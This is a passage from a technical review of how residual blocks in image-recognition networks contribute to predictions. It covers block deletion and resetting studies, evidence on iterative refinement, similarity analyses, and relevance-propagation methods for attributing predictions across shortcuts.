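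Zhang and colleagues left batch normalisation out of these networks to avoid anything that explicitly encourages weights or representations to change. This made the networks less accurate. With batch normalisation and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the 50-layer network had an error of 25.0% on ImageNet. Networks trained with both still divided clearly into critical and robust layers.

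### Redundancy depends on how much is removed

Robust blocks do contribute to a network's predictions, because resetting all of them together does harm. When Zhang and colleagues reset every block except the first of each stage in deep residual networks on CIFAR-10, the predictions failed. In the 152-layer network, they could reset about half of the layers together with far less damage by spreading the resets out, for instance to every other block.

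The three blocks that each add 1 to a channel are in this situation. If deleting a block does no harm, the rest of the network can do without it while all the others are in place. The block may still have a function, and the effects of single deletions cannot be added up to predict the effect of deleting several blocks.

The last column of the table shows roughly how much the robust blocks contribute together. Removing all but the first block of each stage leaves the same four-block network whatever the original depth, so the error is always 9.23% on CIFAR-10 and 41.50% on ImageNet. The other 46 blocks of the 152-layer network reduce the error by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but by 9.8 points on ImageNet, even though the four-block network was trained without them.

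Random branches also helped on ImageNet. The 152-layer network had an error of 35.75% when those 46 blocks kept their starting weights throughout training, almost six points lower than without them. The trained blocks can evidently use random features. A block that can be reset with little effect on accuracy may therefore still contribute to the network, because the reset leaves a working branch in place.

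### How training changes the result

Networks with the same architecture can have different critical layers depending on how they were trained. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared 50 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways on essentially the same ImageNet images. They replaced the weights of one convolutional or fully connected layer at a time with random values, leaving batch normalisation unchanged.

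The researchers measured how far the network's output probabilities moved rather than its accuracy, which can miss large changes. If a reset corrects 500 wrong answers and makes 500 right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although 1,000 predictions are different. On their scale, 0% means unchanged predictions and values near 100% mean completely different ones.

The first convolution, the final classifier and most of the convolutions that open a stage were critical in every version. No layer was dispensable in all 50 versions. For example, the 3×3 convolution in the last block of the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but reached 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method of altering the training images. Training on images deliberately altered to mislead the network made the layers of the first two stages more critical. Modern training procedures also made the early layers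 more important and the deeper ones easier to replace.

No layer is dispensable in every version, a result that Gavrikov and colleagues contrast with earlier findings. A block's position in the design is therefore only a rough guide to how much the network depends on it. Finding out whether a block matters requires testing the particular set of trained weights.

### Deletion in vision transformers

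Researchers have repeated the deletion experiments on vision transformers, which also have shortcuts around their layers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, including Veit, 2021) found that deleting any single block except the first did not substantially reduce accuracy. Accuracy declined gradually as more blocks were deleted at random, and it declined faster in small models.

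Models pretrained on larger image collections were more sensitive to deletions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that these models use more of their capacity, which matches the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the resetting experiments. They also found that the activations after many of the later blocks were highly correlated, although one part of the activations, the vector the model uses to make its final prediction, changed rapidly there. Similar activations before and after a block are therefore weak evidence that the block is unnecessary.

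The effect of removing blocks can vary widely between models. According to *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), a standard vision transformer with 80.3% accuracy on ImageNet lost 7 percentage points after losing one block and fell to 3.3% after losing four. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, started at 86.5% and kept 98.4% of that accuracy after losing ten blocks.

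Each transformer block has two parts, an attention layer and a small fully connected network, each with its own shortcut. In DINOv2, removing ten attention layers left 83.7% of the original accuracy, and removing ten of the fully connected networks left 89.5%. Removing both parts together did less damage than removing either one alone, possibly because the two have adapted to each other and one without the other adds something harmful to the stream. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that removing one part of a block did less damage in their models than removing the whole block, so removing whole blocks is safer in DINOv2 but not in vision transformers generally.

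## Whether successive blocks refine features or build new ones

In the traditional view of a convolutional network, each block computes a more abstract representation than the one before, going from edges to textures to parts to whole objects. In the other view, all the blocks of a stage work on the same features, and each one improves the estimates it receives. The difference matters when modifying a trained network, because a given function should be located in a particular block if each block builds something new, but spread over the stage if the blocks refine a shared estimate.

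### Successive estimates of the same feature

Greff and colleagues suggest that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of that stage's features and the later blocks refine it, so the level of abstraction changes only at the projections between stages. They proposed this partly to explain why deleting or swapping blocks does so little harm. If every block computed entirely new features, removing one would give the next block an input unlike anything it received in training.

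Let aᵢᵏ be the activation of channel i after block k, and Aᵢ the value towards which that channel is converging. The blocks preserve the feature if their estimates are right on average over many images:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

Subtracting this equation for one block from the same equation for the next gives E[Fᵢ] = 0, so each branch must add zero on average. The highway formula follows from similar reasoning. If an old estimate and a new one have independent errors with variances σ²_old and σ²_new, the best weighted average gives the new estimate a weight of

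T = σ²_old / (σ²_old + σ²_new)

With variances of 4 and 1, T is 0.8 and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than either alone.

To test the idea, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 validation images through ResNet-50. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

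This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody can observe Aᵢ, and the obvious substitute is the output of the stage's last block. If the researchers used that output, the error after block k is minus the sum of what the remaining branches add, and such a sum normally shrinks as fewer terms remain. Blocks that added unrelated random numbers with a mean of zero would pass the same test.

Greff and colleagues reproduce an example from Chu and colleagues, who followed one channel through the three blocks of ResNet-50's first stage. After the first block, six of the nine image patches that activated the channel most showed reflections on shiny surfaces, and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the channel became more selective but still detected much the same thing.

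### Each block as a step down the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement without an unobservable target. They treated the loss L as a function of the residual stream h. If each branch adds only a little, a first-order expansion gives

L(h_N) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σ Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂L/∂hⱼ, summed over j from i to N − 1

where h_N is the stream after the last block. Suppose the gradient at some block is (2, −1) and the branch adds (−0.1, 0.2). The dot product is −0.4, so the loss falls by about 0.4. Since training lowers the final loss, it should make each branch's output point against the gradient. The block then works like a step of gradient descent, applied to the activations instead of the weights.

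On CIFAR-10, the cosine between branch output and gradient was negative for every block, and more strongly negative in later blocks. In the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1, an angle of 96 degrees, so the block moves the stream almost at right angles to the gradient. That cosine is still much further from zero than chance would explain, because the stream has 4,096 dimensions at that point and the cosine of two random directions would typically be within about 0.016 of zero.

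The negative cosine is consistent with both refining features and building new ones, because a block that builds a useful new feature also lowers the loss. The size of the change is better evidence. Jastrzębski and colleagues divided the length of each branch's output by the length of its input in four network designs. In the two designs without projections between stages, the first few blocks made large changes to the stream, up to twice its own length, and deleting them ruined the predictions. Later blocks made small changes. In the two designs with projections, the early blocks stood out much less. The researchers conclude that the projections build most of the new features in networks that have them, and that the first blocks must do this in networks without them.

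They also attached the classifier to each block of the last stage and found that accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. In the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, many of the corrected predictions were for borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction. These results fit refinement well, but they cover only the end of the network.

### Repeating and sharing blocks

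If the later blocks all refine the stream in the same way, one block applied several times should be able to replace them. Jastrzębski and colleagues first tried this by applying the last block of the trained 110-layer network 20 more times. The activations exploded unless the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was about five images. The loss on the test set got worse.

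They then trained networks in which all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared one set of weights. Activations exploded again, this time at the start of training, because the network kept applying the same operation. The finished network did worse on new images than a 38-layer network with about as many weights. Most of the problem went away when each repetition had its own batch normalisation, with γ starting at 0.1:

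| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers | 0.57 | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared blocks | 0.57 | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, separate blocks | 1.73 | 6.13% | 27.54% |

The later blocks are similar but not interchangeable. One set of weights can evidently replace the separate weights of many of them, but this lowers performance by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes.

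Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, applied a stricter standard, that of an iterative method in mathematics, which repeats the same step and converges on the answer. For example, to solve 1.5z = 3, one can start with a guess of 3 and repeatedly subtract 0.3 · (1.5 · guess − 3). The guesses (3, 2.55, 2.30 and so on) approach 2, and extra steps only bring them closer.

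Lippl and colleagues trained a small residual network on a two-number version of this problem. It reached the right answer and tolerated the removal of a block, but when they kept applying its last block, the estimate moved away from the answer. Residual networks trained in the usual way on image recognition didn't converge either. Sharing more weights between blocks made the networks more iterative but no more accurate, and forcing the networks to converge reduced their accuracy. If residual blocks refine features, they do so in a looser sense, as a fixed sequence of adjustments fitted to the number of blocks in the network.

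### Similarity maps

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by checking whether the same pairs of images are similar in both. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put the activations of one layer in a matrix X with one row per image, subtract the mean of each column, and compute K = XXᵀ. Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for images i and j. With M computed in the same way for the other layer,

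CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

CKA lies between 0 and 1. For two layers with one channel each, it is the squared correlation between their activations. If three images give activations of 1, 1 and −2 in one layer and 2, 0 and −2 in the other, CKA is 6² / (6 · 8) = 0.75.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA does not change if all activations double or the channel space rotates. CKA can therefore compare layers with different channel counts. But a high score doesn't show refinement in Greff and colleagues' sense, which is that each channel keeps representing the same feature from block to block.

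In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) mapped the similarity between every pair of layers in a residual network. The maps of small networks had a checkerboard pattern, because the sums after each addition resemble one another more than they resemble the activations inside the branches. The maps of larger networks had a large bright square, usually in the last two stages, where many consecutive layers had almost the same representation.

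Nguyen and colleagues call this square "block structure". The term doesn't refer to the blocks a network is built from, and one square can cover many of those, so "plateau" is a less confusing word for it.

A plateau arises when the layers share nearly the same first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most from image to image, and this component accounts for most of the variation. When the researchers removed it, the plateau almost disappeared. This cause is more specific than refinement, though refinement would produce a similar pattern. Plateaus occur in networks that are large for the amount of training data, and smaller networks also develop them when trained on fewer images.

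Several other findings make it unlikely that plateau layers are refining useful features. Plateaus also appear in wide networks without shortcuts (deep ones train too poorly to check). Representations within a plateau differ greatly between training runs, while those outside it match fairly well. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers hardly improve within a plateau, although they improve steadily through networks that lack one. Deleting blocks from a plateau lowers accuracy only slightly, so a plateau is a useful sign of redundancy. However, the ReLUs in plateau layers switch on and off about as often as those elsewhere, so the layers aren't inactive.

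*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), by the same team, traced the pattern to a small group of images. The images that dominated the first principal component had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different random initialisation. If two such images have activations that point in the same direction and are 100 times larger than usual, their entries in K and M are each 10,000 times larger than usual, so the pair contributes 10⁸ times as much to the numerator of CKA as an ordinary pair does.

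Nguyen and colleagues removed the plateau in all three training runs they examined by leaving out the most dominant 10% of images, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. They could also prevent plateaus, without reducing accuracy, by penalising any layer in which the first component explained more than 20% of the variance. We can therefore infer very little from the plateau about what the blocks do with most images.

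CKA also has more general weaknesses. A high score shows that two layers preserve similar geometry, but *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that it doesn't show that one layer copies the other. A low score can also mislead. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, just because one duplicates some features. For example, if two layers have the same 100 uncorrelated channels of equal variance, adding more and more copies of one channel to the second layer adds no information but lowers the CKA between them towards 0.1.

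*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that using few images can inflate the score, but Nguyen and colleagues used an estimator that corrects for this.

### Residual Alignment

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, examined how each block responds to small changes in its input. For a given image, they calculated the branch's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that gives the amount of stretching. In trained residual networks they found four properties:

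1. The representations of an image after successive blocks lie on a straight line, at equal distances.
2. The input and output directions that a block stretches most coincide, and they are the same from block to block.
3. In fully connected networks, the number of directions with any real stretching is at most the number of classes.
4. The largest singular value of block i is about 1/i.

The first property follows from the other three. With two classes there is only one strong direction, and block i multiplies the stream's component along it by 1 + 1/i. A component of 1 becomes 2 after the first block, 2 · 3/2 = 3 after the second and 3 · 4/3 = 4 after the third. The component grows in equal steps, and the rest of the stream stays the same.

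This alignment is the most direct evidence that successive blocks do the same kind of work. It is absent at the start of training and develops as the network learns. Li and Papyan trained networks of eight fully connected blocks with and without shortcuts, and the directions aligned across blocks only in the networks with shortcuts. They used eight blocks because networks with 16 blocks would not train without shortcuts.

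However, the four properties describe training images. For inputs on the boundary between two classes, the steps grow exponentially instead of staying equal. Li and Papyan also used strong weight decay, which they found strengthens the alignment. Their convolutional networks may not be typical, since they reached at most 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a 32-layer residual network trained by Nguyen and colleagues reached 93.5%. In the network Li and Papyan plotted, the 1/i rule held only for blocks near the end.

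### Do design boundaries become functional boundaries?

In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss, Goh and colleagues looked for more cases like AlexNet's split between colour and black-and-white filters. In GoogLeNet's modules, the path with 5×5 filters is often specialised. In the first module, this path has only 32 of the 256 channels but contains all nine that distinguish colour from black and white. In the second, it has 96 of the 480 channels, including all 30 curve-related ones. If channels were assigned to paths at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰, respectively.

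Larger filters may suit some features better, which could explain part of this specialisation. But filter size alone can't explain why the 5×5 path specialises in colour in one module and in curves in the next. Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the early layers of a path develop features that its later layers can use, and the later layers come to rely on those features.

The boundary may also follow a division that would exist without it. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two convolutions in GoogLeNet, where there are no parallel paths, and found that the main difference in how channels connected was again between colour and black and white.

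Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, tested five later modules of the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features, each of which can involve many channels. Bozoukov found colour features concentrated in a 1×1 path and features for animal parts and poses in the 5×5 paths. In the sixth module, the 5×5 path accounts for about 40% to 60% of the size of the animal features. If size means ordinary vector length, a feature spread evenly across all 528 channels would already have about 35% of its size in this path, which contains 64 of them. The specialisation in these modules may therefore be quite mild.

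Residual blocks receive the output of earlier blocks, which parallel branches do not, but Voss and colleagues argue that they can still act like parallel branches because the network adds their outputs together. They report that blocks specialise in very deep networks, such as the 152-layer residual network, but give no measurements.

In residual networks, functional boundaries are more likely to fall between stages than between neighbouring blocks. New representations mostly arise at the projections or in the first few blocks. Later blocks make smaller changes, often in the same directions, and the evidence for refinement is strongest near the output. But sharing weights among those later blocks raises the error, so they must differ in some useful way. None of these experiments identifies a separate function for each block.

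## Tracing a prediction through residual blocks

Instead of asking what a block does for images in general, one can take a single prediction and work out how much each block contributed to it. Residual networks look well suited to this because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose the final stream were simply its starting value x₀ plus the outputs of all n branches. Average pooling and the final fully connected layer are both linear, so the logit for a class with weights w and bias b would split in the same way:

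logit = b + w·x̄₀ + w·F̄₁ + w·F̄₂ + … + w·F̄ₙ

The bars denote averages over all positions in the feature map. With two channels, class weights of 2 and 1, and average branch outputs of 0.5 and −0.2, a block would add 2 · 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the logit. The logit would still be a sum of block contributions with a projection shortcut between stages, because the shortcut only multiplies the earlier terms by a matrix. Researchers could then read each block's contribution separately.

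### Why the sum fails

The standard residual network applies a ReLU after every addition, so a channel's final value may not equal its starting value plus the blocks' outputs. Suppose a channel starts at 1. The first block adds −3, which makes −2, and the ReLU turns this into 0. The second block adds 2, so the channel ends at 2, while the plain sum, 1 − 3 + 2, is 0.

The difference is the amount that the ReLU cut off. Since ReLU(s) = s + max(0, −s), the exact formula is

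final value = start + branch outputs + clipped amounts

which gives 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 in the example. The clipped amount belongs to no single block. It arose because block one added −3 to a channel that held only 1, and with a start of 3 it would have been zero.

One could instead credit each block with the change in the stream, measured after the ReLU. Block one then gets −1 and block two gets 2, which together with the starting value add up to 2. But the −1 no longer depends only on the branch. If the channel had started at 5, the same branch output of −3 would have lowered it by 3.

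Pre-activation networks have no ReLU after the addition, so the last block's output is still a sum of separate contributions, but they apply a final normalisation and ReLU before pooling. The normalisation is fixed after training and keeps the contributions separable. The ReLU generally does not, because the ReLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the ReLUs. For a single image, keeping all the contributions to each positive sum and dropping the rest gives an exact split, but whether a sum is positive depends on all the blocks together.

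In a transformer, no activation function follows the additions, and the last step is usually a layer normalisation, which is linear if one treats its mean and standard deviation for the image as constants. Researchers have therefore split the output of transformer image models into contributions from individual layers.

Even an exact sum would measure only what each block adds directly. A block can also affect the prediction through later branches that use its output, and the sum counts this indirect effect as part of the later blocks' contributions.

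### CLIP: splitting only the last step

Bu and Gandelsman (2025) encountered this problem with CLIP in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Some versions use a vision transformer for the images and others use a residual network. Methods for the transformer versions rely on splitting the output by layer, which isn't possible in the residual versions because they apply a ReLU after each addition.

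Bu and Gandelsman therefore start from the output of the last block and split only what happens after it. CLIP's residual networks replace average pooling with attention pooling, in which several heads each compute their own weighted average over the positions of the map. The image vector is

M = Σₙ Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢₕ · zᵢₙ · vₙₕ

where zᵢₙ is the activation of channel n at position i, aᵢₕ is the weight that head h gives to that position, and vₙₕ is a fixed vector of learned weights. (One extra position holds the average of all the others.) Each head's weights add up to 1 and depend on the image. If a head gives two positions weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the channel's activations there are 4 and 8, this channel and head together contribute 7 · vₙₕ. Bu and Gandelsman call the channels neurons, so each such term belongs to a neuron-head pair.

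They found that a single direction can describe each neuron-head pair. When they replaced every pair's contribution with its component along one direction plus a constant, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons, with all heads added together, lowered it to 66.9%, and four directions per neuron reached only 70.0%. The result for pairs follows almost directly from the formula, because vₙₕ is the same for every image and only its coefficient changes. A whole neuron combines the vectors of 48 heads in proportions that vary from image to image.

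A few pairs account for most of the differences between images. Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions, kept the top 20%, and replaced each of the others with its mean over many images. Accuracy fell by only about 5%. The network may still need the other 80%, since their means stayed in place, but their variation between images matters little.

The contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so we can label them with words. Neuron 624 responds most strongly to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 responds most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it. But the labels are approximate. The text description of that pair combines "butterfly" with a negative amount of "roses" and a positive amount of "grizzlies", and some of the images that activate the pair most do not fit the theme. Bu and Gandelsman report that pairs can still have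 mixed meanings. Far more pairs than neurons have closely related top images, but there are also 48 times as many pairs.

The method also doesn't show which block produced a feature. The last block's output contains everything the stream has carried to that point, and the ReLUs have already merged the contributions of earlier blocks.

### Following one channel through a block

The comparison is much simpler within a single block, because an identity shortcut keeps the channels aligned. One can compare the same channel before the block, at the end of the branch, and after the sum and ReLU. Longon (2024) did this in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* for all but the first block of the 18-layer residual network, which has two blocks in each of its four stages.

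For each channel, Longon used an optimisation procedure to generate one image that strongly activates the channel before the block and another that strongly activates it in the branch. The mix ratio compares how the channel responds to the two images after the sum:

mix ratio = response to the input's image / response to the branch's image

A high ratio means the input feature mostly skips the block, and a low ratio means the branch overwrites it. When the ratio is near 1, the channel responds to both features. In the first block of each stage, where a projection changes the shape of the stream, the branch overwrote the input feature in most channels. Most second blocks had a wider spread of ratios. In channels where the input feature mostly skipped the block, the branch's last convolution and normalisation had smaller weights, so the branch added little.

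This fits the evidence that new features mostly arise at the projections. The last block is an exception, because all its channels had very low ratios even though it has an identity shortcut. ResNet-18 has only two blocks per stage, so it may have little room for blocks that only refine existing features.

Some of the mixed channels seem to respond to one pattern at two sizes. A branch has a larger receptive field than its input, at least until the field covers the whole image, so it can detect a larger version of the same pattern. Suppose a small cylinder produces 4 in the input channel and 0 in the branch, and a large one produces 0 and 4. The sum is 4 in both cases, so the channel after the block responds to cylinders of either size, a property called scale invariance.

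Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, counted a channel as scale-invariant if it met two conditions:

1. Doubling the size of the input's preferred image increases the branch's response to it, and the new response is positive.
2. After the sum, the responses to the two preferred images differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

The 2024 paper had also required the reverse of the first condition, that halving the size of the branch's preferred image increases the input channel's response.

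| Block | Channels that pass | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, second block | 6 | 9.4% |
| Stage 2, first block | 2 | 1.5% |
| Stage 2, second block | 23 | 18% |
| Stage 3, second block | 46 | 18% |
| Stage 3, first block, and both blocks of stage 4 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 1,856 channels, 77 pass, or about 4%. Some of these are probably false positives, a problem Longon also warned about with the stricter 2024 criteria. The first condition sets no minimum for the increase. If the branch's responses to the original and enlarged images were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, three channels in eight would meet it by chance. The second condition removes many of these, but a channel that responds equally to two unrelated features would also pass it. For some channels in stage 3, though, the generated images look convincing, showing the same cylinder or curve at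 two sizes.

To test whether the scale-invariant channels help the network recognise enlarged objects, Longon ablated them by fixing them at their average activations, then measured accuracy on ImageNet images enlarged by cropping the edges. For comparison, Longon did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen channels that had failed the criteria. In both blocks tested, ablating the scale-invariant channels lowered accuracy more, relative to ablating the random ones, when the images were enlarged. The difference was small but appeared at all five degrees of enlargement.

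Scale-invariant channels might be more important generally, so for stage 2 Longon used only random sets of channels that did more damage than the scale-invariant ones on normal images. Such sets were rare in stage 3, where Longon also allowed sets that did slightly less damage. Cropping also removes an object's surroundings, which may hurt recognition for reasons unrelated to size. There is no comparison with a similar network that lacks shortcuts, so it is unclear how much the residual stream matters. An ordinary convolution can also add a small-scale feature to a large-scale one if the previous layer contains both.

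### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, traces a prediction all the way back to the pixels. It starts with the score for one class, treats this as the relevance of that output, and divides it among the activations of the layer before. It then repeats the step until it reaches the image. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of activation i to unit j, normally the activation times a weight, the rule is

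Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes back 6 to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what goes to biases, a property called conservation.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 50 and −49. Many variants avoid this. The z⁺ rule, for example, counts only positive contributions, so it would pass all the relevance to the first activation.

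LRP partly avoids the problem of the ReLU after the addition, because it works with the activations that a particular image produced. In the earlier example, the channel holds 0 when it reaches block two, so the basic rule assigns the final value of 2 entirely to block two's branch. But LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the shortcut and the branch. A plain chain of layers needs no such rule, and some software did not support one. *Restricting the Flow*, a 2020 paper on another attribution method, reports LRP results for VGG-16 but not for ResNet-50 because its implementation could not handle shortcuts.

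Suppose the shortcut carries 6, the branch adds −2, and the sum has a relevance of 4. These are some of the possible rules:

| Rule | To the shortcut | To the branch |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the values, with their signs | 6 | −2 |
| Positive values only | 4 | 0 |
| Equal halves | 2 | 2 |
| In proportion to the absolute values | 3 | 1 |
| Everything to the branch | 0 | 4 |

Every rule conserves the total of 4, but the rules differ on whether the branch helped, hurt or did nothing. Using the signed values matches what the addition did, but, like the basic rule, it produces very large relevances when the values nearly cancel. If the branch added −5.9 instead, the relevances would be 240 and −236.

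Splitting the relevance equally between the shortcut and the branch is simple, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still does it. But an equal split ignores the activations. When the shortcut carries 0 and the branch adds 2, half of the relevance still goes to the shortcut.

### Two methods for residual networks

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, chose the absolute values. If the shortcut carries s and the branch adds m, the shares of the relevance R are

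R_s = R · |s| / (|s| + |m|) and R_m = R · |m| / (|s| + |m|)

Otsuki and colleagues argue that with an identity shortcut, m is the change made by the block's weights, so a larger change should receive more relevance. The shares cannot exceed R, which solves the stability problem. The rule also does not depend on signs, so a branch that lowers an activation can receive positive relevance, as in the table. Inside the branches, they use the z⁺ rule.

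They tested the method on ResNet-50 by adding pixels to an empty image in order of relevance and recording the probability of the correct class. They then removed pixels from the full image in the same order. The insertion-deletion score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so a high score means that the pixels ranked first matter most to the prediction. The comparison included Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, two widely used methods that highlight regions using the channels of the last convolution layer. These are the scores on a set of bird photographs and on ImageNet:

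| Method | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier LRP | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 45.3% | 37.1% |
| Score-CAM | 45.7% | 35.5% |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 58.2% | 54.5% |

Little of this improvement comes from how the method divides relevance at the shortcut. On ImageNet, splitting relevance equally scored 51.7%, only 2.8 points less than the method's own rule. Sending all of it to the branch at identity shortcuts scored 51.0%.

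A final step called heat quantisation, which rounds the relevance map to a few levels, made a much larger difference. In the version that sends all relevance to the branch at identity shortcuts, it raised the score from 37.6% to 51.0%. Without it, that version was barely better than Grad-CAM. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, and rounding can change that order only by creating ties. The gain therefore seems to come from how the test orders tied pixels, rather than from better information about which pixels matter.

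*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) removes the division that causes the instability. Its rule multiplies each contribution by the relevance of the unit it feeds and divides by the number of that unit's inputs, which is never close to zero. Total relevance then changes from layer to layer, which Nyiri and Gibaru accept because they only compare pixels within one image.

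This creates a new problem at shortcuts, because relevance passes through several layers on the branch but not on the shortcut. The two results can therefore differ greatly in scale, and adding them produces visible artefacts. Nyiri and Gibaru rescale the relevance on each path at the start of the block to match that path's total at the end, and then add the two. This reintroduces division by a sum that may be small. It also seems to give the two paths equal total weight if both receive the same relevance at the end of the block, regardless of how much each contributed to the activations.

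Given only the 15% of input values that this method ranked highest, a network built on VGG-16 correctly classified 81% of cat and dog photographs. With the best other version of LRP, it classified 62% correctly. That network has no shortcuts, so the result does not test the rule for shortcuts. On ResNet-50, accuracy was also higher with this method than with the only alternative that Nyiri and Gibaru considered usable. One of the other alternatives repeatedly divided by small values, which caused numerical overflow.

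### Whether conservation justifies the choice

Otsuki and colleagues present conservation as a condition for a valid explanation, and confirm that their relevances add up to the network's output. The five rules in the table show why conservation is not enough. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove more generally that once the proportions in which each unit divides its relevance are fixed, exactly one assignment respects them and conserves the total. The theorem does not determine the proportions, and they point out that it does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

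Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules on VGG-16, and all of them conserved total relevance to within rounding error. They then blurred patches of 200 photographs, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. The area was 0.053 for the basic rule, 0.431 for the z⁺ rule and about zero for a random map.

A rule can also fail to conserve the total relevance at a shortcut. The z⁺ rule assigns relevance only to positive contributions, so it has nowhere to assign it when the shortcut and the branch are both negative, as can happen in ConvNeXt. In the median image, the rule lost 45% of the output for this reason. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the sizes of the two negative values restores conservation. The corrected rule scored 0.216 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.249 for the best rule, which varies its treatment of positive and negative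 contributions with each unit's activation.

A map can score well on such tests without explaining the predicted class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the z⁺ rule produces almost the same map whichever class it is applied to, in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The rule never passes back negative relevance, so each layer replaces the relevances with something like weighted averages, and differences between classes fade.

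Relevances that start out different can quickly become almost identical as they are passed back through the layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each passes ¾ of its relevance to the unit behind it and ¼ to the other. Starting from (1, 0) or (0, 1), the relevances after one layer are (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75). The difference between the two cases halves at every layer and is about 0.001 after ten. If a shortcut carries half of the relevance back unchanged, the difference shrinks by only a quarter per block and is still 0.056 after ten. In ResNet-50, the shortcuts did not prevent this convergence. When Sixt and colleagues started from random relevances instead of a class score, the results for different random starts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

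Otsuki and colleagues use the z⁺ rule inside the branches, so their maps may have the same weakness. Their method is newer than the study by Sixt and colleagues, and its way of dividing relevance at the shortcuts could change the result. The insertion-deletion score is unlikely to reveal whether the maps have this weakness, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that highlights this object will score well even if it would look the same for any other class.

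These tests also evaluate the final pixel map, not the relevance each block receives. Two rules can produce similar maps while assigning very different shares of relevance to the same branch. A block's share of the relevance is therefore weak evidence about its function unless a direct test, such as ablating its filters, supports it.

### Plain networks compared

A plain network such as VGG has no shortcuts at which relevance must be divided, but the choice of rule for ordinary layers still matters a great deal, as the scores for VGG-16 show. The main advantage of a plain network is that all information from the pixels must pass through every layer, so the relevance in any one layer accounts for all the evidence from the image. In a residual network, the relevance at a convolution inside a branch covers only part of that evidence, because the rest goes along the shortcut. A complete account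 requires measuring relevance between blocks or including both paths.

Gibaru and Nyiri used this property to find which channels of VGG-16 carry the evidence from different parts of an animal. They applied the z⁺ rule to 200 photographs of cats and dogs with the head and body marked. The head covered 21% of the typical image but supplied 42% of the class score. Half of its evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolution layer. Of the ten channels that carried the most evidence from the head, typically only three were also among the top ten for the body. This suggests some specialisation among channels, though the figures depend on the z⁺ rule, and Gibaru and Nyiri note that they are not a causal test.

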